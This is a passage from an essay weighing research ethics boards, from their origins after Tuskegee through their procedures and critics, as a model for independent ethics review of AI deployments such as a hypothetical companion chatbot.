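# Research ethics boards as a precedent for independent ethics review of AI deployments

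## What research ethics boards do and why they exist

A research ethics board, or review board, is a committee that must approve a study on people before it begins. Its legal name in the United States is institutional review board (IRB), and in the United Kingdom and many other countries it is called a research ethics committee. The members read the researchers' plan, ask what could happen to participants and what the researchers will tell them, and can refuse permission. About 2,300 such boards operate in the United States, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

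Some writers on artificial intelligence want developers to submit their plans for releasing a system to a similar committee. Whether research ethics boards are a good model depends partly on which studies they review, what they must find before approving a study, and who must seek their approval.

### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

Research ethics boards existed before the law required them. The Nuremberg trials after the Second World War produced a code for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and by the 1960s many American hospitals and medical schools had review committees. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises the first known survey of these committees, which Bernard Barber and colleagues carried out in 1969. Of the 300 biomedical boards in that survey, 70 percent already existed when the US Public Health Service set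 its requirements for review in 1966.

By then the same Public Health Service had spent more than thirty years on a study that no serious review could have approved. It began the study in 1932, with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, to record how untreated syphilis develops. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the federal public health agency CDC, the researchers enrolled 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. They did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and offered free medical examinations, meals and burial insurance in return. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. In 1972 the Associated Press published a story about the study. A government advisory panel then judged it "ethically unjustified" because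 it had yielded so little knowledge for the known risks to the men, and officials ended it that November.

Congress responded with the National Research Act of July 1974. The Act required any institution that applied for federal health money for biomedical or behavioural research on people to establish a review board. It also created a national commission to work out the ethical principles on which such research should rest. The commission took nearly four years, and published its answer in April 1979 as the Belmont Report, named after the conference centre where it had met. The text, available as HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets out three principles:

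- **Respect for persons.** Researchers should treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and should protect those who are less able to, such as young children.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers have an obligation to avoid harm, to make the possible benefits as large as they can and the possible harms as small.
- **Justice.** The burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly, so that researchers do not keep choosing one group because it is easy to reach or to manipulate.

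Each principle has a practical counterpart: informed consent, the weighing of risks against benefits, and the fair selection of subjects. The Tuskegee study failed on all three. The commission acknowledged that the principles do not settle every case, and gave prisoners as an example. Respect for persons seems to require that prisoners be free to volunteer for research, but also that they be protected from prison pressures that might push them into it. The report leaves these demands to be balanced case by case, and research ethics boards do that balancing.

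In 1991, HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same regulations on research with human subjects, which are therefore called the Common Rule. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule stayed virtually unchanged until the agencies published a large revision in January 2017. Researchers had to comply with the revision, known as the "2018 Requirements", from January 2019. It exempted more kinds of study from review and ended the periodic re-examination of many low-risk ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for boards, which are similar to the Common Rule but not identical. In 2022 it proposed bringing the two closer together, but it had not finalised the change as of April 2026.

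### One study, step by step

Suppose a university psychologist wins a federal health grant to find out whether talking to a chatbot every evening for eight weeks makes lonely adults less lonely. The psychologist plans to recruit 200 people, some with a history of depression, and store their conversations for analysis.

The psychologist writes a protocol, which sets out the aim and procedures of the study, and submits it to the board with the consent form. Under the Common Rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the study cannot start until the university certifies to the funding agency that a board has reviewed and approved it.

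Next comes the choice of review level. For the lowest level, federal guidance advises that somebody other than the researcher should make the call.

| Level | Which studies | Who decides | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed types, such as anonymous surveys or brief, harmless tasks for adults who agree in advance | A person at the institution who knows the rules; for some types the board also checks privacy | A study that does not fit the list goes to ordinary review |
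| Expedited | Studies on a published federal list that pose no more than minimal risk; minor changes to approved studies | The chair, or one or more experienced members | None: only the full board can refuse |
| Full | Other studies, including those above minimal risk | A majority of the members at a meeting, with at least one non-scientist present | Yes: approval takes a majority of those present |

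"Minimal risk" means the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A one-off anonymous questionnaire about loneliness would probably be exempt. Eight weeks of nightly conversation are not brief, and a reviewer could reasonably judge that they carry more than minimal risk for people who have been depressed, so the study goes to the full board.

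The board then checks the study against the criteria in section 46.111 of the regulations and may approve it only if all of them are met. First, the researchers must have minimised the risks by using a sound design and not exposing anyone to danger needlessly. A board might ask the psychologist to screen out applicants who are currently suicidal. The remaining risks must also be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The regulation gives no scale for "reasonable", so the members have to judge, but they should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the study's findings.

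Researchers must select subjects equitably. If the psychologist proposed to recruit only students from his or her own class, the board would want a better reason than convenience. It would also want to know whether the students felt free to decline.

Consent takes up more of the regulation than any other criterion. The consent form must open with a concise account of the main reasons for and against joining. It must explain the study's purpose, length and procedures, the foreseeable risks, any suitable alternatives, and how far the researchers will keep records confidential. It must also state that participants can leave at any time without penalty. The psychologist's study would not qualify for a waiver of consent, which for most research a board can grant only if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it.

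Two further criteria apply "when appropriate", and both are appropriate here. The study needs a plan for monitoring the data to keep participants safe, and it must adequately protect privacy, which is especially important when the data are two months of what someone confided in the evenings. If some participants are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, such as children or people with impaired decision-making, the study needs additional safeguards for them.

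The board can approve the study, require changes before approval, or refuse. It gives its decision in writing, and if it refuses, it must state its reasons and let the researcher respond. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not authorize one without its approval. This makes the board's refusal a veto, at least on paper, whereas many advisory committees can only recommend.

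The board's authority continues after the study starts. The psychologist must report unexpected problems that put people at risk and get approval before changing the procedures, unless the change removes an immediate hazard. The board re-examines a study of this kind at least once a year, a process called continuing review, and may send someone to observe the research or the consent process. It can suspend or end its approval if the researchers do not follow its conditions or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm. If a participant attempted suicide after a session with the chatbot, the board could halt the study, and would have to report the suspension and its reasons to the university and the funding agency.

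### Who sits on a board and where its power comes from

A US board has at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science and at least one with nonscientific matters. At least one must have no other tie to the institution, whether personal or through close family. Even a five-member university board with four university employees would satisfy this rule. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not take part in the review. The board can invite outside specialists to advise, but they cannot vote. Some boards are independent of any research institution and review studies for a fee.

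A board's legal force comes from conditions on federal funding and from rules on testing medical products. An institution that wants funding for research on people from an agency under the Common Rule must give a written assurance that it will follow the rule, and the agency may not support the work without one. A company that tests a new drug or medical device on people generally needs a board's approval, whoever is paying. Under eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards*, the current text of the FDA's rules, the FDA may disregard data from an unreviewed trial when the company later applies to sell the product.

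Outside those two routes, federal law mostly leaves the matter to the institution. For example, GAO notes that a board may review privately funded research on a new surgical technique even though no federal requirement applies. *Assurance Process*, from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the boards, explains that universities can promise to treat all their research alike, whatever its funding. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) announced that the office was revising the assurance form, partly to clarify how the rules apply to research that HHS itself conducts or supports. State law can add further protections.

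In the United Kingdom, the committees that review health research belong to a national service rather than to the hospital or university running the study. The law requires their approval for some research, such as drug trials and studies of adults who cannot consent. Health-service policy covers much of the rest, and universities run separate committees for other work.

### A companion chatbot about to be released

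Deployment means making an AI system available for real use by the public, business customers or the company that built it. In a deployment plan, the developer states what it will release and to whom, what harms it expects, what safeguards it has added, how it will monitor the system, and under what conditions it will withdraw the system.

A hypothetical company is about to release a companion chatbot, an app people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. The app stores what users confide and automatically messages those who have been away for a few days. In its deployment plan, the company writes that it will offer the app to adults in the United States and expects two million users in the first year. It expects some users to become dependent on the app, some to turn to it when suicidal, and some children to get past the age check. It will block sexual content on accounts that look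 underage, display a crisis line when a user writes about self-harm, and let users switch off the automatic messages. Staff will read a sample of flagged conversations every week. If the crisis line fails to appear in more than a set share of those conversations, the company will take the app down until it fixes the fault.

No general US law requires the company to show this plan to a review board. The release involves no federal research money, and the FDA's rules on boards would apply only if the company were testing the app as a medical device, for instance as a treatment for depression. In *Questions on regulations for process development and purchased human cells*, WCG, a company that sells board review, gives a biotechnology firm the general rule that the regulations do not cover a privately funded activity that the FDA does not regulate, unless the organisation has chosen to apply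 them. An uncertain outcome does not by itself make a launch "research" in the legal sense, which means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Consumer-protection and product-liability law still apply to the company, but neither requires an ethics committee to review the plan before launch.

So the psychologist needs a board's permission to try a chatbot on 200 volunteers who have signed a consent form, while the company can offer much the same software to two million customers without asking one. The Congressional Research Service lists a related issue for policymakers, which is whether the Common Rule adequately protects people whose identifiable information is used to develop AI applications. That issue concerns the data used to build a system, whereas the companion chatbot raises the question of what happens to people once the system is in use.

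Deployment review is the proposal to close that gap by having people independent of the developer review the ethics of a deployment plan before release. Supporters argue that the history of research ethics boards gives good reason to adopt it, because the boards show that a society can make powerful researchers justify the risks they impose on others before they impose them. Critics of the boards argue that copying them would bring delay and paperwork to AI without much evidence that either protects anyone. Others would instead use technical audits, which test the system itself, and product law, which holds the company responsible for the harm it does.

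## The case for ethics review before an AI system is released

Supporters of deployment review disagree about who should sit on the committee and how much power it should have, but their proposals draw on a common argument. It has five premises:

1. Releasing a new AI system exposes many people to risks that nobody fully knows in advance.
2. Most of those people have not meaningfully consented to the risks.
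3. The developer gains from the release, so its judgement of the risks is biased.
4. Outsiders who examine the plan before release can find some of the harms and get the developer to reduce them.
5. The cost of doing this, in money, delay and postponed benefits, is acceptable.

Therefore a developer should have to submit its deployment plan to independent ethics review before release. This conclusion follows from the premises only if we also accept a moral rule that society already applies to scientists: anyone who puts other people at risk should first justify the risk to someone with no stake in going ahead.

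### Release as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel defends the first premise in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He considers technologies so new that society has little experience of using them. Predictions and laboratory tests cannot establish what such a technology will do, because much depends on how people adopt it and change their habits around it. Society learns its effects by introducing it. Van de Poel therefore treats the introduction as a social experiment and argues that it should meet conditions based on the ethics of research on people. These include starting small, watching for harm, being able to stop, and giving vulnerable people extra protection.

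The companion chatbot fits this description because the company can only guess how many users will become dependent on it until people have used it for months.

If nobody can know the risks before release, a review committee cannot know them either. Van de Poel's conditions suggest a way around this, because reviewers do not have to predict every harm if they can require a small first release and a workable plan for withdrawal. A committee could let the chatbot company start with 5,000 users and ask for figures on dependence before allowing more. But much of the protection would then come from the staged release, and rather little from a single approval before launch. Van de Poel also wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment, and independence alone does not give a committee of experts that legitimacy.

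The premise about consent comes from consumer law as much as from philosophy. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), the law professor Ryan Calo argued that companies know more than their customers and usually control the setting in which they deal with them. This is often harmless because both sides gain. But Calo pointed to banks that used software to process withdrawals in whatever order produced the most overdraft fees, and he imagined marketers using data to find when someone trying to avoid junk food is least able to resist it. He wrote that anyone paying attention "should feel like a guinea pig". A customer who accepts a company's terms has not meaningfully agreed to these practices.

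The people affected by an AI system may not be the ones who agreed to use it. In *Looking before we leap*, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia (2023) describes a nonprofit health-care provider whose mental-health supporters used ChatGPT to write replies more quickly. The founder claimed that the experiment was exempt from requirements to get users' informed consent, which set off a long argument on social media. Kherroubi Garcia thinks research ethics committees are best equipped to handle such questions.

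The precedent of research ethics boards supports reviewing AI deployments even if users really did read and understand the terms. Under the Common Rule, consent does not replace review, so a psychologist needs a board's approval even to study willing volunteers. But adults can buy motorcycles without a committee first deciding that the risk to them is reasonable, and the existence of research ethics boards does not settle whether releasing a chatbot is more like running a study or selling a motorcycle.

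### From company committees to a binding veto

The best support for the premise about bias comes from the history of research ethics. The officials behind the Tuskegee study made no money from it, yet they ended it only after outsiders exposed and condemned it. An AI company deciding whether to release a product also faces pressure from investors and competitors.

Even so, Calo's proposal kept review inside the company. He thought it "would not be appropriate" to subject companies to the Belmont Report and academic review, because they must work fast and at scale, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. Government or industry would commission a new statement of principles for research on consumers, and each company that does such research at scale would set up a small committee of employees. The committee would fast-track projects clearly meant to benefit customers. It would look harder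 at others, such as a test of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding a refund. Calo admitted that companies would find ways to game the system, but he expected the habit of thinking problems through to improve what they did. He also told companies that review would help them avoid scandals and perhaps earn them some protection from regulators.

Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome took up the idea in 2015, after Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions caused a public dispute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's introduction to their article, *Beyond the Common Rule*, they were interested in surprising uses of personal data, where asking everyone for consent may not be feasible. They looked to research boards for guiding principles and ways of holding companies to account. They also expanded on a White House draft bill that proposed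 "Privacy Review Boards" for data uses outside the original context. When a company cannot get consent, review by a committee partly replaces it.

Sara Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, moved from consumer data to AI and worked out the most detailed design. She chose the biosafety committee as her main model, partly because it sorts experiments into risk groups. US institutions set up these committees after scientists paused some genetic engineering research in the 1970s. Jordan proposes four groups for AI. The lowest contains systems that don't threaten anyone's welfare or capacity to decide, such as software that adjusts a game to the player. The highest contains systems that could do irreparable damage and for which countermeasures are a long way off. A federal committee, as well as the local one, could review work in the third and fourth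 groups and some deployments, including the release of a system that can't be reliably shut down. A companion chatbot might belong in the second or third group, depending on how seriously reviewers took the risk of users becoming dependent on it.

Reid Blackman, who runs a consultancy on digital ethics, presented the idea to business readers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2021. According to *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*, a summary of his advice by the engineers' association IEEE, each company should decide whether its board has the final word, though a board with more authority will probably reduce risk more. Blackman's board would keep its decisions consistent by comparing each case with earlier ones.

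The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), which Kherroubi Garcia helped to write, instead proposes improving the research ethics committees that universities and companies already have. Researchers would describe the effects of their work on society as well as on participants, and committees would review high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect data and again when they publish. Because the proposals concern research, they would affect commercial releases only indirectly.

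Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose the strongest power in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a protected right for institutions to veto the transfer or deployment of AI. The veto would not restrict inquiry or publication. It would apply only when a case meets conditions set in advance, such as a credible prospect of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law. Developers could appeal, and people who objected to a project would be protected from retaliation. Sahoo and colleagues do not propose a general review of every new model, but most of their reasoning would apply to such a review.

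In April 2026, ten Chinese government bodies issued trial rules on ethics review of AI research and development (unofficially translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). Applicants must describe their data, algorithms, intended product and its users. They must also assess the ethical risks of the product's expected use and submit plans for monitoring and emergencies. This is close to a deployment plan, although the rules cover development work that carries ethical risks rather than launches. Government-organised experts must re-examine some high-risk projects, including systems that combine human and machine and significantly affect behaviour or emotions. That might include a companion chatbot, unless another approval process already covered its ethics.

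| Proposal | Who reviews | What they review | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calo | A small committee of employees with varied training | New projects that study consumers | No stated power |
| Jordan | At least seven people with AI expertise among them, including one community member from outside | A form describing the system, who will interact with it, risks, benefits, security and conflicts of interest | Yes, for work that needs approval |
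| Blackman | Engineers, lawyers, ethicists, subject specialists and at least one outsider | Research and products, preferably before development begins | The company decides |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Existing research ethics committees, with more varied members | A research proposal and a statement of its wider effects | Yes |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Technical experts, ethicists and affected communities, with equal power | Transfers and deployments that could lead to listed abuses | Yes, if the case meets set conditions |
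| Chinese rules | An in-house committee or an outside service centre | A project plan, risk assessment and emergency plan | Yes, with reasons |

### Advice or veto

Deployment review can be as weak as an internal committee that gives advice or as strong as an independent body whose refusal the developer must obey. Blackman's board, or a committee under the Chinese rules, could have the final say and still consist mostly of employees.

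If developers are biased when they judge their own releases, that is a reason to have outsiders review them, since employees share the company's interest in the launch. To justify giving the outsiders a veto, supporters also have to show that companies would ignore good advice.

Sahoo and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Responsibility for a deployment is spread over so many people that each can blame the others. An organisation that holds back loses money to competitors that do not. And a thorough ethics document can make people feel they have dealt with a problem when they have changed nothing.

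They turn these reasons into a small mathematical model. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of actors in the chain and α is the probability that each one coordinates. With the default values of six actors and 0.95, the share is about 13 percent. A second equation weighs what competitors gain by giving up restraint against the reputation and costs that come with keeping it. With its default values, competitors settle at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is full restraint. The model multiplies the two figures to find how much harm an ethics process prevents, so even perfect documentation prevents only about 2 percent, while a fully enforced veto prevents all of it.

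That last result is an assumption, because the model sets the enforceable share to 1 as soon as a veto exists. The model gives a clear reason why advice might fail, but it is not evidence that vetoes work.

Research ethics boards can veto research, so they are a good precedent for binding review of AI systems but a poor one for advisory review. Phoebe Friesen, who has studied how boards handle AI, says in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* that many boards in the technology industry are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view". Such a panel lacks the authority of a research ethics board, even if the company calls it a review board.

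Research ethics boards are a much weaker precedent for independence, because the Common Rule requires only one member from outside the institution, and supporters of the strong proposal want reviewers to be more independent than that.

In September 2026, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* that more than 100 AI experts had signed a public letter calling for more independent oversight of the most advanced AI companies. The same month, Suzanne Nossel (2026) discussed what oversight of AI would need in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, drawing on experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. The board published its own open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026), on 1 October. Independent oversight is broader than ethics review,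 however, and a technical auditor could also provide it.

Giving a committee the power to refuse a release leaves open whose ethics it will apply. CSET, a Georgetown University centre, translated the earlier Chinese draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to the translation's introduction, the committees are to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Supporters of a veto therefore have to consider the risk that reviewers will refuse for bad reasons, as well as the worry, raised by critics of the boards, that they will approve everything.

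### Finding harms in time, and at what cost

Blackman recommends early review because it is cheaper to change a project before it is built. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that AI research turns into products unusually fast. Companies were selling services that generate images from text less than a year after the initial research came out. Unexamined assumptions from the research go straight into the product, where they are harder to correct, a problem the institute calls "ethical debt".

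Outsiders might catch several problems in the plan for the companion chatbot. Someone who has worked on a crisis line might ask why staff will read only a sample of the flagged conversations each week. A child-protection specialist would notice that the plan blocks sexual content for suspected children but still lets them use the companion. Any careful reader might object that the automatic messages to people who have been away seem likely to increase the dependence that the company itself predicts. The company's staff could have raised all of these points, but they may have reasons not to.

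The precedent is less useful for showing whether reviewers catch such things in practice. Sahoo and colleagues say that boards have demonstrably reduced the harms of research, because studies as abusive as Tuskegee are now rare. But much else changed over the same period, including the law and what the public would tolerate. Many hospitals also had boards before the federal government required them, so comparing the two periods does not isolate the boards' effect.

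The Ada Lovelace Institute also lists failures. Researchers got institutional ethics approval for image-recognition systems that supposedly identified gay people or criminals from pictures. The institute drew on workshops with 42 members of research institutions, eight expert interviews, and earlier studies. It concluded that many committees lack the training and resources to assess AI, and that a single committee struggles to foresee harms that appear later. It sensibly recommends repeated review, wider expertise, and questions about effects on society, which Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review already asks grant applicants. But a committee with all these improvements would be of a new kind, and the record of ordinary boards cannot show that it would work.

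Supporters try to limit the burden of review by reserving most of the effort for the riskiest systems. Jordan would require only a notification for the lowest-risk projects and exempt some classroom demonstrations altogether. The Chinese rules normally give reviewers 30 days, let two members handle minor cases, and limit most emergency reviews to 72 hours. Companies may object that review would expose their trade secrets. Jordan replies that drug companies have protected theirs while registering trials publicly.

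However, the cost of existing boards may understate what a deployment board would cost. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that committee members often work unpaid and don't always have time to read an application properly, and it wants institutions to pay them. A deployment board would need people who understand both AI systems and the lives of those who use them, and AI companies pay such people well.

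China may eventually provide better figures. A pilot of its new ethics review system began on 9 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review*. The results will need careful reading, since SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an analysis for European standards bodies, notes that the rules contain no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws.

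Delaying a release can also do harm. If the companion chatbot makes people less lonely, every month of review leaves up to two million people without that help. The experience of research boards is evidence that universities and drug companies can operate under review, but not that reviewing a product is worth the delay. That depends on how much harm the review prevents.

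## The case against copying research ethics boards

The best-known critics of research ethics boards want different things. Carl Schneider, a professor of law and medicine at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the boards do more harm than good and should be abolished. The historian Zachary Schrag, who wrote *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), would exempt the social sciences and humanities from their review. In *From Oversight to Overkill*, Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer who once sat on Stanford's board, argues for keeping the boards but returning to the lighter system that existed before 1998. In *The New Censorship* (2004), the constitutional lawyer Philip Hamburger objects to requiring researchers to get permission before they talk to people.

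These books and articles are about research, not AI. Their criticisms would also apply to deployment review if the faults arise because a committee can refuse a project without being held accountable for the benefits it delays. If the faults come from particular American rules, the designers of a new board could leave those rules out.

### Blame for harm but not for delay

If a board approves a study and a participant dies, the board's institution may face a lawsuit, federal sanctions and bad publicity. If the board refuses the study, the patients whom the results would have helped never find out. Schneider told Inside Higher Ed that boards therefore restrict too much for too little reason, and that researchers can't risk antagonising a committee with so much power over their work. Even thoughtful, well-meaning board members can respond to these incentives.

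Whitney thinks federal enforcement made the problem much worse. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their board, HHS suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002, after a series of research scandals. Inspectors looked largely for procedural faults, such as incomplete records, and universities hired compliance staff to avoid such faults. The staff of Northwestern University's board grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007, according to a review of Whitney's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

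One of Whitney's main examples is ISIS-2, a trial in sixteen countries in the 1980s. It tested aspirin together with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, on people having heart attacks. Doctors could already give or withhold these drugs without asking anyone. In Britain, the doctors in the trial asked patients for consent and used common sense about how much to explain. In the United States, a Harvard board required a four-page form that listed every possible risk, including the unpleasant taste of aspirin, and patients had to sign it during their heart attack. The American part of the trial recruited a hundred times more slowly, relative to population, and the trial finished six months late. The treatment nearly halved deaths, and the review estimates that about 6,000 people died because of the delay.

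That figure depends on how quickly doctors would have acted on an earlier result, but even a tenth of it would exceed any harm that a warning about the taste of aspirin was likely to prevent. But British patients also had some protection, so the comparison is between heavy and light consent procedures. It supports Whitney's reforms more than abolition.

In another of his cases, nurses in Michigan reminded doctors to follow a safety checklist in intensive care. The ethics board at Johns Hopkins had approved the study, but the federal Office for Human Research Protections stopped it and demanded consent from every patient, doctor and nurse. The office relented about six months later, after a public campaign. It had overruled a sensible decision, so a deployment board with reasonable members might still become timid because of whoever oversees it.

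Whitney found five unexpected deaths in research in the past 25 years, which the review compares with costs of about $1.6 billion a year. The blogger also guesses, with low confidence and from a handful of examples, that delays due to boards kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. The five deaths don't measure the boards' benefit, because they happened with boards in place, and nobody knows how many deaths the boards prevented. Whitney himself called the subject "a largely data-free zone" in a comment that Astral Codex Ten published later.

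Opponents of AI licensing make the same argument about unseen harm. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that caution "kills quietly", for example by delaying faster diagnosis and better hospital cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* predicts that officials would block potentially life-saving services on a hunch that the services might someday give bad information.

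Both pieces argue from the FDA's record of approving drugs. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026) also blames ethics review for deaths, but much of its evidence is about drug approval, such as medicines that reached China years after the United States. A drug regulator decides whether a product works and is safe enough to sell, usually after years of trials, whereas a research board reviews a plan for a study. We therefore can't infer much from the length of the FDA's delays about how long deployment review would take. Officials reviewing deployments would have a similar incentive, though, because they would probably be blamed for approving a dangerous chatbot but not for holding up a useful one.

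Designers could try to correct this by holding reviewers accountable for delays too. One of the blog's readers describes a practice at Google, where a business committee sets a tolerable crash rate, and too few crashes count as a sign that engineers are releasing changes too slowly. A deployment board could at least publish how long its reviews take and defend the figure.

### How long review takes

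Some defenders doubt that boards cause much delay. In 2026, Min-Fu Tsan made this case against Pearce. According to Pearce's *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026), Tsan argues that there are no data showing that boards delay trials, and that a rule requiring a single board for federally funded studies at several sites has removed the old duplication.

Pearce replies with a large study in which the median time from the first planning call to a central board's approval was 216 days, which presumably includes the time researchers spent preparing their application. An experiment with "real-time" review, which cut the wait from 63 days to 18.8, is better evidence. It shows that boards had been causing unnecessary delay, but also that they could reduce it.

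Some boards are already fairly quick. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* gives these figures for new studies that received a final decision in the third quarter of 2026:

| Level of review | Decisions | Median days | Range in days | Three-quarters done within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 81 | 7 | 0 to 50 | 17 days |
| Expedited | 32 | 5 | 0 to 108 | 11 days |
| Full | 9 | 22 | 1 to 109 | 41 days |

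Researchers mostly seem content with this. In a survey covering 92 studies from the first half of 2026, 91 percent agreed that the review time was acceptable. But the university surveys people only after they receive a decision, so it misses anyone who gave up. Researchers may also avoid criticising a board they will need again. Most of those IFP interviewed would criticise their own board only anonymously.

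Published review times also leave out the work done before submission. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one low-risk study of hospital improvement through 14 sites. The boards took 14 days on average to approve it, but the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit it, perhaps because they were unsure what the regulations required. Schneider cites reports that dealing with boards can consume 15 percent of a multisite study's budget.

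Applicants cause some of the delay by submitting incomplete applications, which *Improving the process of research ethics review* lists among the reasons for slow decisions, along with too little administrative support and the volume of work. At one institution, a committee took a median of 53 days to review large commercial drug trials because it was repeating a scientific review that the FDA had already done, according to *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*. After training and feedback, it became as fast as the institution's other committees.

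Removing layers of review helps, but less than reformers hoped. In a trial of flu vaccines, hospitals that accepted a central board's decision got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 at other hospitals, IFP reports. Some of the hospitals that accepted the decision still repeated parts of the review. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) found that many institutions were still struggling with the single-board rule years after it took effect. Proposals such as Jordan's, in which a local and a federal committee could both examine a high-risk AI system, could have similar problems.

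### When delay costs more than it saves

A simple test captures the trade-off. Review pays if

**p × d × H > C + T × B**

Here p is the chance that a release would cause serious harm without review, d is the share of that harm that review prevents, and H is the size of the harm. On the other side, C is the cost of carrying out the review, T is the number of days it delays the release, and B is the product's net benefit per day.

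In an invented example, with harm and benefit measured in the same unit, p is 0.02, d is 0.3, H is 10,000, C is 10 and B is 1. Review then prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 60 units of harm. If it takes 30 days, the losses are 10 + 30 = 40 units and it is worth doing. If it takes 60 days, the losses are 70 units and it does more harm than good. The break-even point is 50 days.

The critics' complaint about blame is, in effect, that boards consider p and H but ignore T × B. Their complaint about harmless work is that p is often tiny. If p is 0.001, review prevents only 3 units of harm, so it fails the test even if the board decides immediately.

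A new AI review board could measure C and T within about a year of starting work. But nobody has good figures for p or H when a system is new, and nobody knows d, since even research boards lack good evidence of how much harm they prevent. B might be negative, because if the companion chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, delaying it benefits them.

People also disagree about B for AI as a whole. One reader of the Whitney review suggested a board for AI research "as part of a larger package of capabilities-slowing policy". For someone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous, the boards' slowness is a reason to copy them. By contrast, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Daniel Lyons (2026) expects a reported plan for government approval of new models to bring little gain in security and significant harm to innovation and competition. The two could agree on every fact about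 how boards work and still disagree about whether to have one.

Defenders can also reject the test because it adds up harms and benefits regardless of who is harmed and who benefits. The philosopher Hans Jonas, who influenced the early debate on research ethics, held that society may not sacrifice a few people's rights for medical advances, and that "progress is an optional goal". Someone who agrees with Jonas could want review even where its harms outweigh its benefits. But that position is easier to hold about research subjects than about a product that many of its users want.

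### The same study, different answers

Schneider cites a study in which one board thought it was too dangerous to give participants vitamin A and another thought it was too dangerous to withhold it. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, a critical review of Schneider's book, responds to the example by saying that one person's incoherence is another's flexibility. That is reasonable when a case depends on a difficult moral judgement, but it doesn't help much here, because the two boards could not both have been right about vitamin A.

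Much of the disagreement is about more basic questions, such as what level of review a study needs. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a study of hospital infections at 68 hospitals. The researchers said it qualified for expedited review under the federal criteria, but 14 hospitals treated it as exempt and 12 sent it to the full board. In the study that Patel and colleagues followed, two of the 14 boards reviewed the protocol at a full meeting while the other 12 expedited it, and 11 sites required documented consent while the rest did not. IFP cites a review of 52 studies of boards, which found that boards varied widely in how long they took and what they decided, even on identical protocols.

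The boards in these examples often reached the same decision in the end. Every site in Patel's study went ahead. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* reports that all the boards in a Canadian project to improve care at several hospitals eventually approved the protocol without changes, and takes this as a reason to think that the repeated reviews achieved little except delay. It seems that the vitamin A case is unusual and that researchers ordinarily have to satisfy several sets of demands to get the same permission.

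Reformers want boards to keep better records of their decisions. Relias Media's *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* describes a plan for boards to write short summaries as they make decisions, so that members can look up how their board treated similar studies. In *Research Censorship on Campus*, a review of Schneider's book, George Annas proposes that a national body hear appeals and publish its reasons, as a court does.

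A single national board for AI would avoid contradictions between boards, but if only one committee sees each deployment plan, nobody learns whether another would have decided differently. The board could find out by sending a sample of plans to two separate panels.

### Harmless work and a growing remit

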